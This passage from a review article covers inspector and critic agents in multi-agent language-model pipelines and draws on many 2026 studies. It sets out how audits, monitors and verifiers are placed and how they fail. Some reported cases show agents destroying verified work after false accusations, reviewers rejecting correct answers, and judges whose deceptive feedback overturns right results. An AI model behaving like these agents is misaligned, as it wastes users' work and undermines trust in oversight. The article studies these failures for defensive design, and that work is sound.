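CAVE-Bench measures how often a false alarm leads to damage, not how often false alarms occur. At these damage rates, a critic that wrongly flagged 10% of correct work would cause about 1% to 6% of all correct work to be spoiled. This is a rough guide, because most of the accusations in CAVE-Bench came from sources other than critic agents, such as teammates, forged notices, misleading logs, project instructions and the agent's own notes. Across all the models, agents did damage in 54% of runs when the accusation came from project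 instructions, but in 12% when the doubt came from their own notes. The estimate is also rough because CAVE-Bench deliberately prevents agents from testing whether an accusation is right, which they can do in many pipelines.

Mao and colleagues then tried three defences with GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, each in four different software set-ups:

| Defence | Runs with damage | Average share of later events that failed |
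|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 34.4% |
| Rule in the instructions: no reversal of verified work without new evidence that the agent can check | 13.2% | 11.4% |
| Gate that blocks destructive actions until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms again | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| The same gate, active only when the agent seems to be giving in or ignoring evidence | 10.8% | 8.9% |

The last gate reduced harm by 74%. Stopping the damaging action worked even when the agent had already accepted the blame. The written rule did almost as well without blocking any tools.

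Every accusation in the test was false, so an agent that ignored all criticism would have got a perfect score. The decisive evidence was also always unavailable, which is the situation these defences are designed for. In ordinary use, the defences would sometimes also block a justified repair. Mao and colleagues suggest testing justified accusations. Until somebody does, the 74% is evidence only that the gate lowers the disruption rate. The gate makes a critic more useful overall only if it prevents more disruptions than recoveries.

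### False alarms that nobody counts

Outside tests, developers may not know how many false alarms their critics raise. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial financial analysis system with more than 50 agents, including critics that can veto work. In 392 of 522 sessions, the work needed at least one correction before it passed or reached the user. The paper counts all 392 as containing errors and reports that two of the critics caught 88% of them.

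They also say they can't measure false alarms, because nobody recorded whether the rejected work was correct. Some of the errors the critics "caught" may therefore not have been errors. The extra rounds of work used 38.6% of the credits customers paid for those 392 sessions and 21.8% of the processing time. An unjustified rejection uses more credits and time even if the final answer is right.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues argue that false alarms correct themselves because later versions eventually win approval. But approval from the same critic doesn't show that the new version is as good as the rejected one. In a small test, they also asked a single model to verify its reconciliation of nine invoices. The request led the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one in three of five trials. The test included no wrong first answers, so it can't show how many the same request would have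 fixed.

False alarms are also hard to notice when reviewers discard work instead of returning it. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for software defects in which reviewing agents try to refute each suspected defect, and only those that survive go forward. This keeps false reports from reaching software maintainers, but there is no automatic way to bring back a real defect that the reviewers reject. In one case, the reviewers unanimously rejected a real overflow bug in the lcms2 library, now listed as CVE-2026-41254, and it survived only because a person overruled them.

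## What must an inspector have that the other agents lack?

An inspector may do better than the agents it checks because it is more capable, runs on a different model that makes different mistakes, or has evidence they didn't have. Of these advantages, new evidence has the most consistent support. Greater ability often helps too, but even very strong models review some kinds of work poorly. Using a different model with no other advantage can make results worse.

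### Three reviewers, one set of answers

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, a 2026 study by Faizan Tanveer, compares three reviewers on the same work. An executor running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems once each and got 52 right. Each reviewer then read all 100 answers, without an answer key, and accepted or rejected each one. After a rejection, the executor read the criticism and revised its answer once. Every problem has a numerical answer, so a program could grade the results instead of a language model.

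One reviewer used the same model as the executor. Another used gpt-oss-20b, from a different model family, and the third used Llama 3.1 8B, which can solve almost none of these problems itself.

| Reviewer | Recall | False alarm rate | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers made wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Same model | 85% | 35% | 9 | 3 | 58% |
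| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Self-review, in which the executor's own model acted as inspector, caught the most errors, but inspection by gpt-oss-20b led to more repairs. Self-review flagged 41 of the 48 wrong answers. The executor changed 32 of those, correcting 9 and replacing the other 23 with different wrong answers. gpt-oss-20b flagged only 27, of which the executor changed 24 and corrected 12. Its rejections were also far more precise: 27 of 28 were justified, compared with 41 of 59 for self-review.

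The 12-point gain from gpt-oss-20b is statistically significant. The 6-point gain from self-review could be chance, and so could the difference in final accuracy between the two. The difference in false alarms is much less likely to be chance. On 17 problems, self-review rejected a correct answer that gpt-oss-20b accepted, and the reverse never happened.

### Why self-review looked harmless

Self-review rejected 18 correct answers. The executor gave the same answer again after 15 of these rejections, which Tanveer calls revision inertia, and changed the other three answers to wrong ones. In one case, the executor had correctly answered 17 to a question about circles through sets of three points, but changed its answer to 7 after the reviewer objected that some of the circles would coincide.

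In the worst case, the executor would have changed its answer after all 18 false rejections and got each one wrong, leaving its accuracy at 52 + 9 − 18 = 43%, well below its accuracy with no review. A reviewer that seems safe with an executor that rarely changes its answers could therefore do serious harm with one that changes them more readily, so testers should count false rejections as well as spoiled answers.

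The results come from one executor, one round of revision and one narrow set of problems. To stay within a provider's usage limit, Tanveer showed the reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which could remove an early mistake from view. Even with this shortened input, the software could not read 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews and counted them as acceptances. This lowers the model's measured recall, but it may also hide some of its false alarms. Llama's results also depend on the shortening, because Llama returned mostly empty text when it received the full input.

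The reviewers also differ in both ability and model family, so the experiment can't show whether gpt-oss-20b did better because it was better at mathematics or because it didn't share the executor's tendencies.

### Ability or a different model?

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, come closer to separating the two by having each of two models review both its own work and the other's. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote programs for 116 medium and hard competition problems. A reviewer then read each draft without running it and submitted either the same draft or a new version as the final program.

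| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

An inspector needs more than a different underlying model. GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's 10 failed programs but broke 13 of the 106 that worked. By the break-even formula from the previous section, revision at those rates helps only if Claude fails more than 29% of the problems, and it failed only 9%. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding medians with a new one that failed. The prompt may have encouraged such rewriting because it always required a complete program, without a separate decision on whether to change anything.

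Claude improved GPT-5.5's programs by 18 points, fixing 26 and breaking 5. Some of this gain probably comes from having a stronger model solve the problem. The reviewed programs did slightly worse than the ones Claude wrote alone, and they cost about twice as much. A developer who can afford a stronger model for reviewing should also try giving it the original task.

With only two models, Xiang and colleagues can't say how much the difference between model families contributes when ability is equal. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, cover far more pairs, using 37 open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They study a system in which a solver keeps producing answers until a verifier accepts one, and define the verifier's gain as

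gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all the solver's answers that are right.

If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers its verifier accepts are right, the gain from verification is 15 points. Gains were largest when the solver and verifier came from different model families and smallest when a model checked itself. They shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Better solvers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

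Part of this pattern may have little to do with model family. A strong model's own answers contain fewer errors to filter out than those of the average model from another family. Lu and colleagues also suggest that newer reasoning models already get much of the benefit by checking themselves as they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

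A different model can still find errors that the original model misses. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. A fresh session of Opus found 56 errors in one review, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Only 35 errors appeared in both reviews, so together the two models found 85 (57%), while two reviews by Opus found 64 (43%).

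But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many planted errors as the mixed pair (52% compared with 57% on the documents where all the reviews succeeded), and the difference could be chance. The mixed pair's advantage over two same-model reviews may therefore come from GPT-5.4's ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, had no advantage over same-model review. Song matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors automatically and didn't check the matches by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

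### Strong reviewers that can't tell right from wrong

Ability didn't solve the problem in the largest test of recent coding agents. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents a total of 21,800 reviews to do. Each reviewer saw 1,090 wrong implementations of a software request and 1,090 correct ones, and could write and run its own tests. Hidden tests taken from the original software projects determined which implementations were correct. Four of the reviewers show the range:

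| Reviewer | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 45% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 58% |

GPT-6 Astra rejected correct code almost as often as wrong code. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best at telling the two apart, but it approved more than three-quarters of the wrong code. The wrong implementations were difficult cases because their authors had already tested them and submitted them as finished. Errors that survive this testing are also the most likely to reach a reviewer in practice.

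The reviewers' tests ran and exercised the code in at least 94% of reviews, but even the best reviewer's tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 13% of pairs. Running a test produces new evidence only if the test checks for the right behaviour, and a reviewer that misunderstands the request will probably write a test based on the same misunderstanding.

Reviewing another model's code mostly made the GPT reviewers stricter, rather than better at telling wrong code from correct code. Each flagged 30 to 36 percentage points more of the wrong code when another model had written it, but also 27 to 31 points more of the correct code. Tanveer found almost the opposite bias in Gemini, which rejected many of its own correct answers, so developers can't assume that a model will be lenient with itself.

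### Supplying the missing fact

An inspector with outside information can help even when its underlying model is no better than the other agents' models. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) built a checker that uses fixed rules to look up facts the working model may never have learned. It picks out claims such as a compound's molecular formula and compares them with public databases. If a claim doesn't match, the checker sends the database value to the model, which rewrites its answer. Across four models and 528 questions, this cut the error rate for formulas from 22% to 4%.

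When the checker supplied a reference value, the models repaired 80% to 97% of flagged errors, depending on the type of claim. Polat and colleagues also tried a detector that could only signal doubt. It flagged a compound's formation energy (the energy change when the compound forms from its elements) when the same model's repeated answers disagreed. Adding this detector raised recall from 19% to about 94%, but only 46% of the answers it sent back were right after the new attempt, and overall accuracy didn't improve.

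The two repair figures aren't fully comparable. The higher range covers several types of claim and mostly measures whether a model copies a value it was just given. The doubt detector also flagged most of the correct formation energies, so the 46% seems to include answers that were already right. The repair rate for wrong answers may therefore be lower, which would make the advantage of supplying a fact larger.

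Extra reasoning without outside evidence made the models' formation energies less accurate. When Polat and colleagues asked the models to criticise their own answers, the models corrected 35 wrong answers but changed 55 right ones to wrong.

Evidence has to concern the same quantity as the claim. In a check of band gaps, a property that affects how well a material conducts electricity, the database contained calculated values, which are usually lower than experimental ones. A simple comparison flagged 116 answers as errors, but 107 of them were correct experimental values. Evidence also has to cover the final answer. In 52 tasks that required further calculation, accuracy didn't improve when the program checked only the underlying facts (83% before, 80% after), but it rose to 90% when the program also checked the calculated result.

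Even a little specific evidence helps in programming. Cuadron and Gupta told GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 only that their work had failed a check, and the agents repaired about 30% of their mistakes in one round. Repeating the message for up to eight rounds raised this to 54–59%. Telling the agents once which tests had failed worked about as well as telling them for three rounds that their work was wrong.

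### Building evidence from checks

Most programming tasks have no database of correct answers, so an inspector has to produce its own evidence. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, divide this work among six language-model roles and an ordinary program that decides the verdict:

1. An extractor lists the claims behind the agent's result and how they depend on one another, before any check has run.
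2. A compiler works out what must be true for each claim to hold. For the finished result, it sees the task and the starting state but not the agent's own account, so the agent can't lower the standard.
3. A critic looks for a case where every check would pass although the claim is false, or where a check would fail although the claim is true.
4. An oracle proposes a procedure for each check, an executor runs it, and a judger reviews whether the outcome really settles the question.
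5. The program combines the outcomes into a verdict, from Verified down to Refuted.

The program never counts a crashed, missing or unreadable check as a pass. To verify a finished result, it requires at least some evidence from the files the agent delivered, not just the agent's activity record. No language model can award a pass, but the models still choose the checks and judge the evidence, so their mistakes can lead the program to the wrong verdict.

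In one case, an agent wrote a fast program for a matrix calculation, and it passed the benchmark's official tests. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one where rounding made the result break a condition stated in the task. The official tests checked correctness on only one matrix of each size, so a reviewer that relied on them would have had no reason to object.

Sun and colleagues first used the system to choose among five recorded attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. The choice mattered in 36 tasks, where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. The system found a successful attempt in 30 of these, compared with 24 for a method that scored the written records. Both used the same backbone model, so ability and model family can't explain the difference. However, the system's checks took tens of minutes per attempt, while each comparison of records took seconds. The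 system also got credit when a successful attempt tied for first place, so its result looks somewhat better than it would if it had to pick one attempt.

They then let the same agent work with and without the verifier. With it, the agent received failed checks while it was working and could correct its mistakes:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
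| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (reproducing software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

Across the three sets, the agent solved 30 tasks only with the verifier and 9 only without it. This is good evidence of a benefit, although each task ran only once in each condition. The work also took about ten times as long with the verifier, and the agent working alone didn't get the same extra computation, so some of the gain may come from additional attempts rather than from the verifier's evidence.

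The six failures in the selection test show where ability still matters. In two, the checks treated the agent's own output as the correct answer. In another two, the verifier rejected the only successful attempt because it read an instruction too literally, and in the last two it couldn't run the decisive check. A stronger backbone model corrected some mistakes of this kind. In a search task, it did not accept the agent's own ranking of documents as proof that the ranking was right. But it still approved a database repair by comparing the result with the agent's own repaired database. A more capable inspector can make better use of independent evidence, but it still has to find that evidence.

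### What the Challenger can still contribute

The Challenger uses the same model as the other agents and has no new evidence. Its instructions add permission to use knowledge that, as Huang and colleagues point out, agents usually already have.

Permission to challenge other agents can be enough to catch planted errors, because the backbone model can often avoid such errors itself. This helps explain why the Challenger alone restored most of the performance that Self-collaboration had lost.

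Natural errors are a harder test, because the model made them while trying to get the answer right. A second look can still help if the model didn't check thoroughly the first time. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own programs in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, it fixed 21 and broke 6, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 3 and broke 3. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already done most of the checking while writing, since it took 86 seconds per problem compared with 39 for GPT-5.5. A Challenger is therefore likely to help most in a pipeline whose agents work quickly and don't question one another, but it can't supply a fact, such as a formation energy, that its backbone model never learned.

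## Where in the pipeline should an inspector look, and how often?

An inspector is most useful when it checks work before other agents build on it, but it doesn't have to check everything. In the most direct test, auditing 40% of the possible points restored almost as much as auditing all of them, while using fewer tokens and raising fewer false alarms. Checking only the finished output is too late for many errors, because the original mistake may no longer be visible.

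### Checking at the end or along the way

*The Hallucination Snowball* follows 346 planted wrong numbers through a pipeline of four agents that write financial reports. A researcher copies figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns the results into prose, and a reviewer checks the prose for consistency without seeing the filings. For example, the researcher's message might give Boeing's cost of goods as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst then calculates an increase from the wrong figure, the writer attributes the increase to supply problems, and the reviewer approves the explanation.

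When GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the correct figures, it flagged 72% of the planted errors in the researcher's output and 51% in the final report. An automatic comparison with reference figures caught 92% of them in the researcher's output and 67% in the final report.

The same paper then compares three arrangements of an automatic number check:

| Check | Planted errors left at the end | Reports free of planted errors | Quality rating (1 to 5) |
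|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 18.6% | 4.16 |
| After the last agent only | 58.4% | 20.0% | 4.44 |
| At every handoff | 16.2% | 68.6% | 3.93 |

The difference between the last two rows overstates the harm of checking only at the end. The end check could only detect errors, while the handoff checks could also pass a correction to the next agent. The drop in recall, 21 to 25 points, is a fairer measure. An end check that could send the report back would probably do much better than 58.4%, but up to four agents would have to redo their work.

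Almost all the benefit came from the check right after the researcher, which caught 75.4% of the errors, compared with 76.9% for all three checks together. This partly reflects the experiment's design, in which every planted error entered at the researcher's stage. An early check can't catch a mistake that the writer makes later. The quality rating was lower because, after 87 of the 266 catches, the next agent removed the incorrect number without adding the correct one.

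Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, describe mathematically how errors build up along a chain. Each agent makes a new error with probability g, and a check on its input catches an inherited error with a probability equal to the check's recall. The share of faulty outputs then changes from one agent to the next as follows:

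next share = g + (1 − g) × (1 − recall) × current share.

If each agent has a 5% chance of introducing an error (g = 5%) and nobody checks anything, 40% of outputs are faulty after ten agents, and the share approaches 100% as the chain grows. Checks with 50% recall at every handoff keep the share below 10%. Perfect checks would lower it only to 5%, because the last agent can still introduce an error after its input is checked. In this model, mediocre checks at every handoff give most of the benefit of perfect ones.

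The model assumes that errors are independent, that agents never notice inherited errors and that checks raise no false alarms. Anand and Singh tested it in simulation, not in working pipelines. Under the model, a check is worthwhile only if the inherited errors it removes would do enough harm to outweigh the resources it uses. According to *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), when the token budget is fixed, those resources include the work the next agent could have done with the tokens used for checking and retrying.

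### How BRA-Audit chooses its audit points

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, propose a way to place a limited number of inspections in each round of a run:

1. After each round, the software draws a dependency graph. Each node is a piece of work, such as a message or a tool result, and arrows run from it to everything that used it.
2. Each node gets a weight: the number of rounds since its agent was last audited, multiplied by one plus the number of nodes downstream.
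3. A node's exposure is its own weight plus the weights of all the earlier nodes that reach it without passing through an audit point. Adding up the exposures of all nodes gives the cumulative unchecked exposure.
4. The software picks the audit point that lowers this total the most, recalculates, and picks again until it has used up the budget. This is a greedy choice, because it takes the best next step without comparing all combinations.
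5. In the next round, the inspector reads everything between each audit point and the ones before it. If it finds no fault, the rest of the round treats that point as trusted, which is risky if the inspector is wrong. If it finds a fault, the software blocks the output and rolls back the affected work. The agents then redo that work and the inspector checks it again.

Suppose five nodes form a chain, and every agent's audit gap is 1. The weights are then 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

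| Node | Weight | Exposure without audits | Exposure removed by an audit here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 9 × 3 = 27 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 12 × 2 = 24 |
| 4 | 2 | 14 | 14 × 1 = 14 |
| 5 | 1 | 15 | 15 × 0 = 0 |

An audit removes the exposure accumulated up to the audited node from every later node. Node 2 is the best place for it, reducing total exposure from 55 to 28. Later audits cover more work but protect fewer nodes, ranging from one piece of work and four later nodes at node 1 to four pieces of work and one later node at node 4.

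Under this formula, auditing the last node has no value, so BRA-Audit has a separate rule that the final round always includes an audit of the agent producing the final result.

The audit gap keeps the inspector from returning only to the same nodes. If the agent at node 4 had an audit gap of eight rounds, its weight would rise from 2 to 16, and an audit there would remove 28, one more than at node 2.

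The greedy method doesn't always find the best combination. With two audit points in this chain, it picks nodes 2 and 3 and leaves an exposure of 22, while nodes 1 and 3 would leave 21. More importantly, the formula doesn't account for what the messages contain or how reliable each agent is, so a careful agent and a careless one in the same position get the same weight.

### What each defence restored

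The main trial used AgentsNet, a benchmark in which 4, 8 or 16 agents solve coordination problems, such as choosing a leader, by exchanging messages over a network. Wang and colleagues made 20% of the agents faulty, and the average score fell from 0.816 to 0.441. They then compared six defences, all with the same backbone model:

| Defence | How it works | Score | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
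| No faults, no defence | – | 0.816 | 26.7 |
| Faults, no defence | – | 0.441 | 39.5 |
| GuardAgent | Turns safety requirements into executable checks | 0.574 | 42.8 |
| AuditAgent | Audits each round | 0.714 | 48.4 |
| TrinityGuard | Uses monitors assigned in advance | 0.763 | 55.0 |
| BRA-Audit | Audits selected points | 0.821 | 54.5 |
| PeerGuard | Has agents inspect one another as they interact | 0.836 | 65.8 |
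| Multi-agent debate | Has agents discuss their answers repeatedly | 0.866 | 76.1 |

Ordinary debate scored highest and used the most resources. It also outscored the runs without faults, so some of its gain probably comes from improving answers in general rather than from correcting the effects of faults.

BRA-Audit used 17% fewer tokens than PeerGuard and 28% fewer than debate. The faulty agents had already raised token use to 39.5 thousand before any defence was added, so these percentages understate the difference between the defences themselves. BRA-Audit added 15.0 thousand tokens, PeerGuard 26.3 thousand and debate 36.6 thousand. PeerGuard scored 1.5 points higher than BRA-Audit, but this could be chance, because the standard deviation between repeated runs reached almost 2%.

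The results on other tasks were less clear. On 150 logic questions from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), BRA-Audit and TrinityGuard both got 86.0% right and used about the same number of tokens. PeerGuard got 88.7% right and debate 93.3%. On an open-ended task in which agents develop research ideas, BRA-Audit scored 0.902, well above TrinityGuard's 0.808 and just below PeerGuard's 0.908.

BRA-Audit also used more tokens in larger networks, adding about 5 thousand to a faulty run with 4 agents and 32 thousand to one with 16. Wang and colleagues didn't test a check of the final output alone, which would use fewer tokens, so their trial can't show how much BRA-Audit improves on it.

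### How many audits are enough?

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of possible points that the inspector audits. These are their results on the BBH questions, with tokens in thousands:

| Share audited | Score | Tokens for audits | Tokens for redone work | All tokens | False alarms on clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76.0% | 0.7 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 0% |
| 40%, chosen at random | 82.0% | 2.1 | 1.8 | 8.0 | – |
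| 40%, chosen by BRA-Audit | 86.0% | 2.1 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 4.7% |
| 60% | 87.3% | 3.9 | 1.4 | 9.6 | – |
| 100% | 89.3% | 5.6 | 0.9 | 11.3 | 12.0% |

More frequent audits find errors sooner, so the agents have less to redo. But the extra audits use more tokens than they save. Raising the audit rate from 40% to 100% added 3.5 thousand tokens of auditing and saved 0.9 thousand tokens of redone work, while raising the score by only 3.3 points.

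On the research task, full auditing scored slightly lower than auditing 40% of the points (0.897 against 0.902), and false alarms on clean runs rose from 6% to 16%. The inspector raised no false alarms on clean runs in either task when it audited 20%. Every scored run contained faulty agents, which favours frequent auditing. In ordinary use, the best share to audit also depends on how often agents are faulty, as in the earlier break-even calculation.

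The random audits show that auditing at all matters more than which points are audited. Faulty agents had lowered the BBH score to 39.3%. Random audits raised it by 42.7 points, and BRA-Audit's formula added another 4.0. On the research task, random audits achieved 85% of BRA-Audit's gain. This is probably because the inspector reads everything back to the previous audit points, so even a badly placed audit covers much of the run. Random audits at the same rate also led to slightly less redone work than the formula did on both tasks.

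In the formula, the time since an agent's last audit seems to matter more than its position in the graph. Removing the time since the last audit lowered the AgentsNet score from 0.821 to 0.758, while removing the position measure, a count of downstream nodes, lowered it to 0.793. A developer who wants something simpler could start by auditing agents in rotation, although Wang and colleagues didn't test that.

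### Raising an alarm during the run

BRA-Audit sets its schedule before each round starts. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead has an inspector read the run so far after every step and decide whether to let it continue or raise an alarm. When it raises an alarm, the inspector identifies the decisive error and the agent responsible for it. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have let the run succeed.

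Zhang and colleagues collected 2,272 runs in mathematics, coding and question answering, about half of them failures. Roughly two-thirds of the failures came from errors planted in successful runs. In the rest, language models located the decisive error afterwards. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, first on pairs of partial runs that were identical except that one also included the decisive error. Next, they had it give full verdicts and rewarded it for naming the right step and agent.

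They tested it on 169 successful and 163 failed runs held out of training. For each alarm in a failed run, the software went back to the step the inspector had named, gave the agent the diagnosis and let the run continue.

| Inspector | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failed runs with the exact step found | Failed runs rescued | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | 2.4% | 59.5% | 65.6% | 1.0 |
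| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.2% | 54.0% | 60.1% | 25.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.8% | 38.0% | 44.2% | 3.6 |

AgentForesight-7B scored 66.4 out of 100 on a combined measure that rewards finding the exact step of an error and penalises false alarms. The best of the other models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 46.6.

The false alarm rates show that checking after every step is risky, because a single false alarm is enough to interrupt a run. The runs averaged 11.5 steps. If alarms at different steps were independent, a false alarm rate of 5% per step would interrupt about 45% of successful runs, close to the figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An inspector that works well on single messages may therefore be unusable for checking every step.

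AgentForesight-7B was often slightly late. Of its 125 alarms in failed runs, 40% came at the decisive error and 35% one step later. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better when only immediate alarms counted, flagging the decisive error in 41% of failed runs, compared with 29% for AgentForesight-7B. A one-step delay hardly matters if the agents can redo the work, but the alarm may come too late if that step sends a payment or deletes a file.

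The rescue rate of 65.6% probably overstates what the alarms would achieve in practice. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare it with simply rerunning the failed tasks, and many of the failures came from runs that had succeeded before the researchers planted an error. The combined score was 77 in mathematics and 79 in coding, where most failures had planted errors, but only 49 in question answering, where most were natural. Planting may not explain the whole gap, because the tasks also differ. AgentForesight-7B also had the advantage of training on runs from the same collection. Zhang and colleagues advise against using its alarms to shut down runs automatically.

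### Calling the critic only when an agent is unsure

Another way to save checks is to let the working agent's own uncertainty trigger them. Park, Im and Kwon (2026), in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, use the probabilities that an agent's backbone model gives to each action available at a step. Their score has two parts:

- The spread of the probabilities (normalised entropy), which is 0 if the model puts everything on one action and 1 if it rates all actions equally.
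- An extra 1 point if the best two actions are nearly tied, meaning that the best is less than about 1.22 times as probable as the next.

The software calls the critic if the score is above 0.4. An agent that gives 90% to one of ten actions and divides the rest equally has a score of 0.24 and acts alone. If its top two actions have 40% and 35%, they count as a near tie, and the software calls the critic. The critic runs on the same backbone model as the agent, which carries out any valid action the critic suggests. The researchers also retrain the agent on its successes after every ten successful tasks.

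They tested the method in ALFWorld, the household simulation from the earlier false-alarm tests, in BabyAI, where an agent follows instructions in a grid world, and on the simulated shopping site WebShop. These results are for Qwen2.5-7B, with thousands of tokens per task in brackets:

| Tasks | No critic | Critic at every step | Critic when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 25.4% (55) | 74.8% (273) | 78.3% (56) |
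| BabyAI | 38.1% (55) | 69.6% (377) | 70.0% (78) |
| WebShop | 13.2% (11) | 33.2% (57) | 37.0% (9) |

In ALFWorld, the software called the critic 2.6 times per task instead of 14.7. The token savings are large on all three sets of tasks, but the gain in accuracy is less certain. Another table gives 62.0% for calling the critic at every step in ALFWorld, and with a 32-billion-parameter model in BabyAI, calling the critic at every step was more accurate (86.2% compared with 82.8%).

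Most of the improvement over working alone comes from the critic. Without retraining, selective criticism still reached 72.3% in ALFWorld, while retraining without a critic reached only 30.2%. Vasudev and colleagues' failure-predicting critic, also tested in ALFWorld, gained at most 2.8 points. One likely reason is that the selective critic suggests a specific action instead of only warning the agent.

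The method's main weakness is that it misses errors an agent makes confidently. Park and colleagues compared 178 of an agent's choices in BabyAI with those of a reference program. The two disagreed on 45% of the choices with the highest uncertainty scores, but also on 18% of those with the lowest. A critic that reviewed only the most uncertain quarter of the choices would have seen 20 of the 52 disagreements. The experiments also had no planted errors, and an agent that trusts a wrong message from another agent may show no uncertainty.

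Disagreement between agents has the same weakness as a trigger. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculate what happens when nine agents vote on a yes-or-no question and a checker, wrong 2% of the time, can replace the result in about a quarter of cases. Each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in a tenth of cases all nine rely on the same bad evidence and are wrong much more often:

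| Cases to check | Wrong results if bad evidence misleads 80% of agents | Wrong results if it misleads 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| Random cases | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Close votes | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Cases with the largest expected gain | 7.9% | 6.7% |

When the shared evidence misleads 90% of the agents, unanimous votes are wrong 24% of the time. Checking them first gives the best result, while checking close votes is worse than checking at random. These results are exact calculations for an idealised vote, without any language models. The best rule also requires error rates that a developer would have to measure. Krishnamaneni and Kurni suggest estimating them by checking a sample of cases at every level of agreement, including unanimous votes.

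## Is the inspector itself a point of failure?

An inspector can introduce errors into a pipeline as well as remove them, and the harm depends largely on whether it can comment on, block or rewrite messages. Huang and colleagues don't report a test with a faulty Inspector. The closest evidence comes from experiments where a judge either gave agents wrong feedback or read a misleading note about the work it was checking. In both kinds of experiment, a single wrong message often overturned a correct answer or verdict.

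### Three kinds of failure

An inspector can miss an error, object to a correct message, or go wrong repeatedly because it is faulty or something it reads has misled it. Its powers determine how far the damage spreads:

| Failure | Can only comment | Can block | Can rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses an error | The error goes through, and later agents may check it less because it passed | Same | Same |
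| Objects to a correct message | Other agents can still reject the objection | The pipeline loses a correct message | Every recipient gets a wrong version, and none sees the original |
| Is faulty or misled | Other agents get many bad comments | It can stop all work | It can put errors into any message |

Suppose an inspector wrongly objects to 9 of 90 correct messages, and the other agents follow a third of its comments. If it can only comment, 3 correct messages become wrong. If it blocks messages, 9 are lost but none becomes wrong. If it rewrites them, as many as 9 become wrong. Rewriting fixed the most wrong answers in the earlier comparison, but it also puts the most correct ones at risk. But in Huang and colleagues' runs without planted errors, the Inspector alone hardly changed the scores.

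Agents that only comment on answers can still cause a pipeline to discard a correct one. *VerifyMAS* (2026) describes a run in which a solver correctly calculated an electric field of 1,500 newtons per coulomb, which is the force divided by the charge given in the question. An evaluator rejected the calculation. A critic then misread the conversation, treated the solver's answer as wrong and accepted a later answer of 300, which became the final answer.

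### Faults in senior roles

An inspector that rewrites messages decides what the other agents work from, much as a manager does. Huang and colleagues compared faults in agents that hand out tasks with faults in agents that carry them out. Camel scored 29.3 on the coding problems with a faulty assistant and 25.3 with a faulty user agent, which instructs the assistant. MetaGPT scored 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager.

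This is weak evidence that faults in senior roles do more harm. The gaps amount to only seven or eight problems in each system. Huang and colleagues also attribute all four scores to AutoTransform, but the two worker scores are identical to their AutoInject results, so the comparison may mix two ways of planting errors. The finding also may not apply to inspectors, because a product manager sets the task at the start, while an inspector acts on work that already exists.

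### Agents that receive wrong feedback

Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, tested what happens when the judge is wrong. An agent answered a question, a judge criticised the answer, and the agent could then revise it. The researchers told the agent to assess the criticism and change its answer only if justified. Some judges objected to every answer, and others objected only to correct ones.

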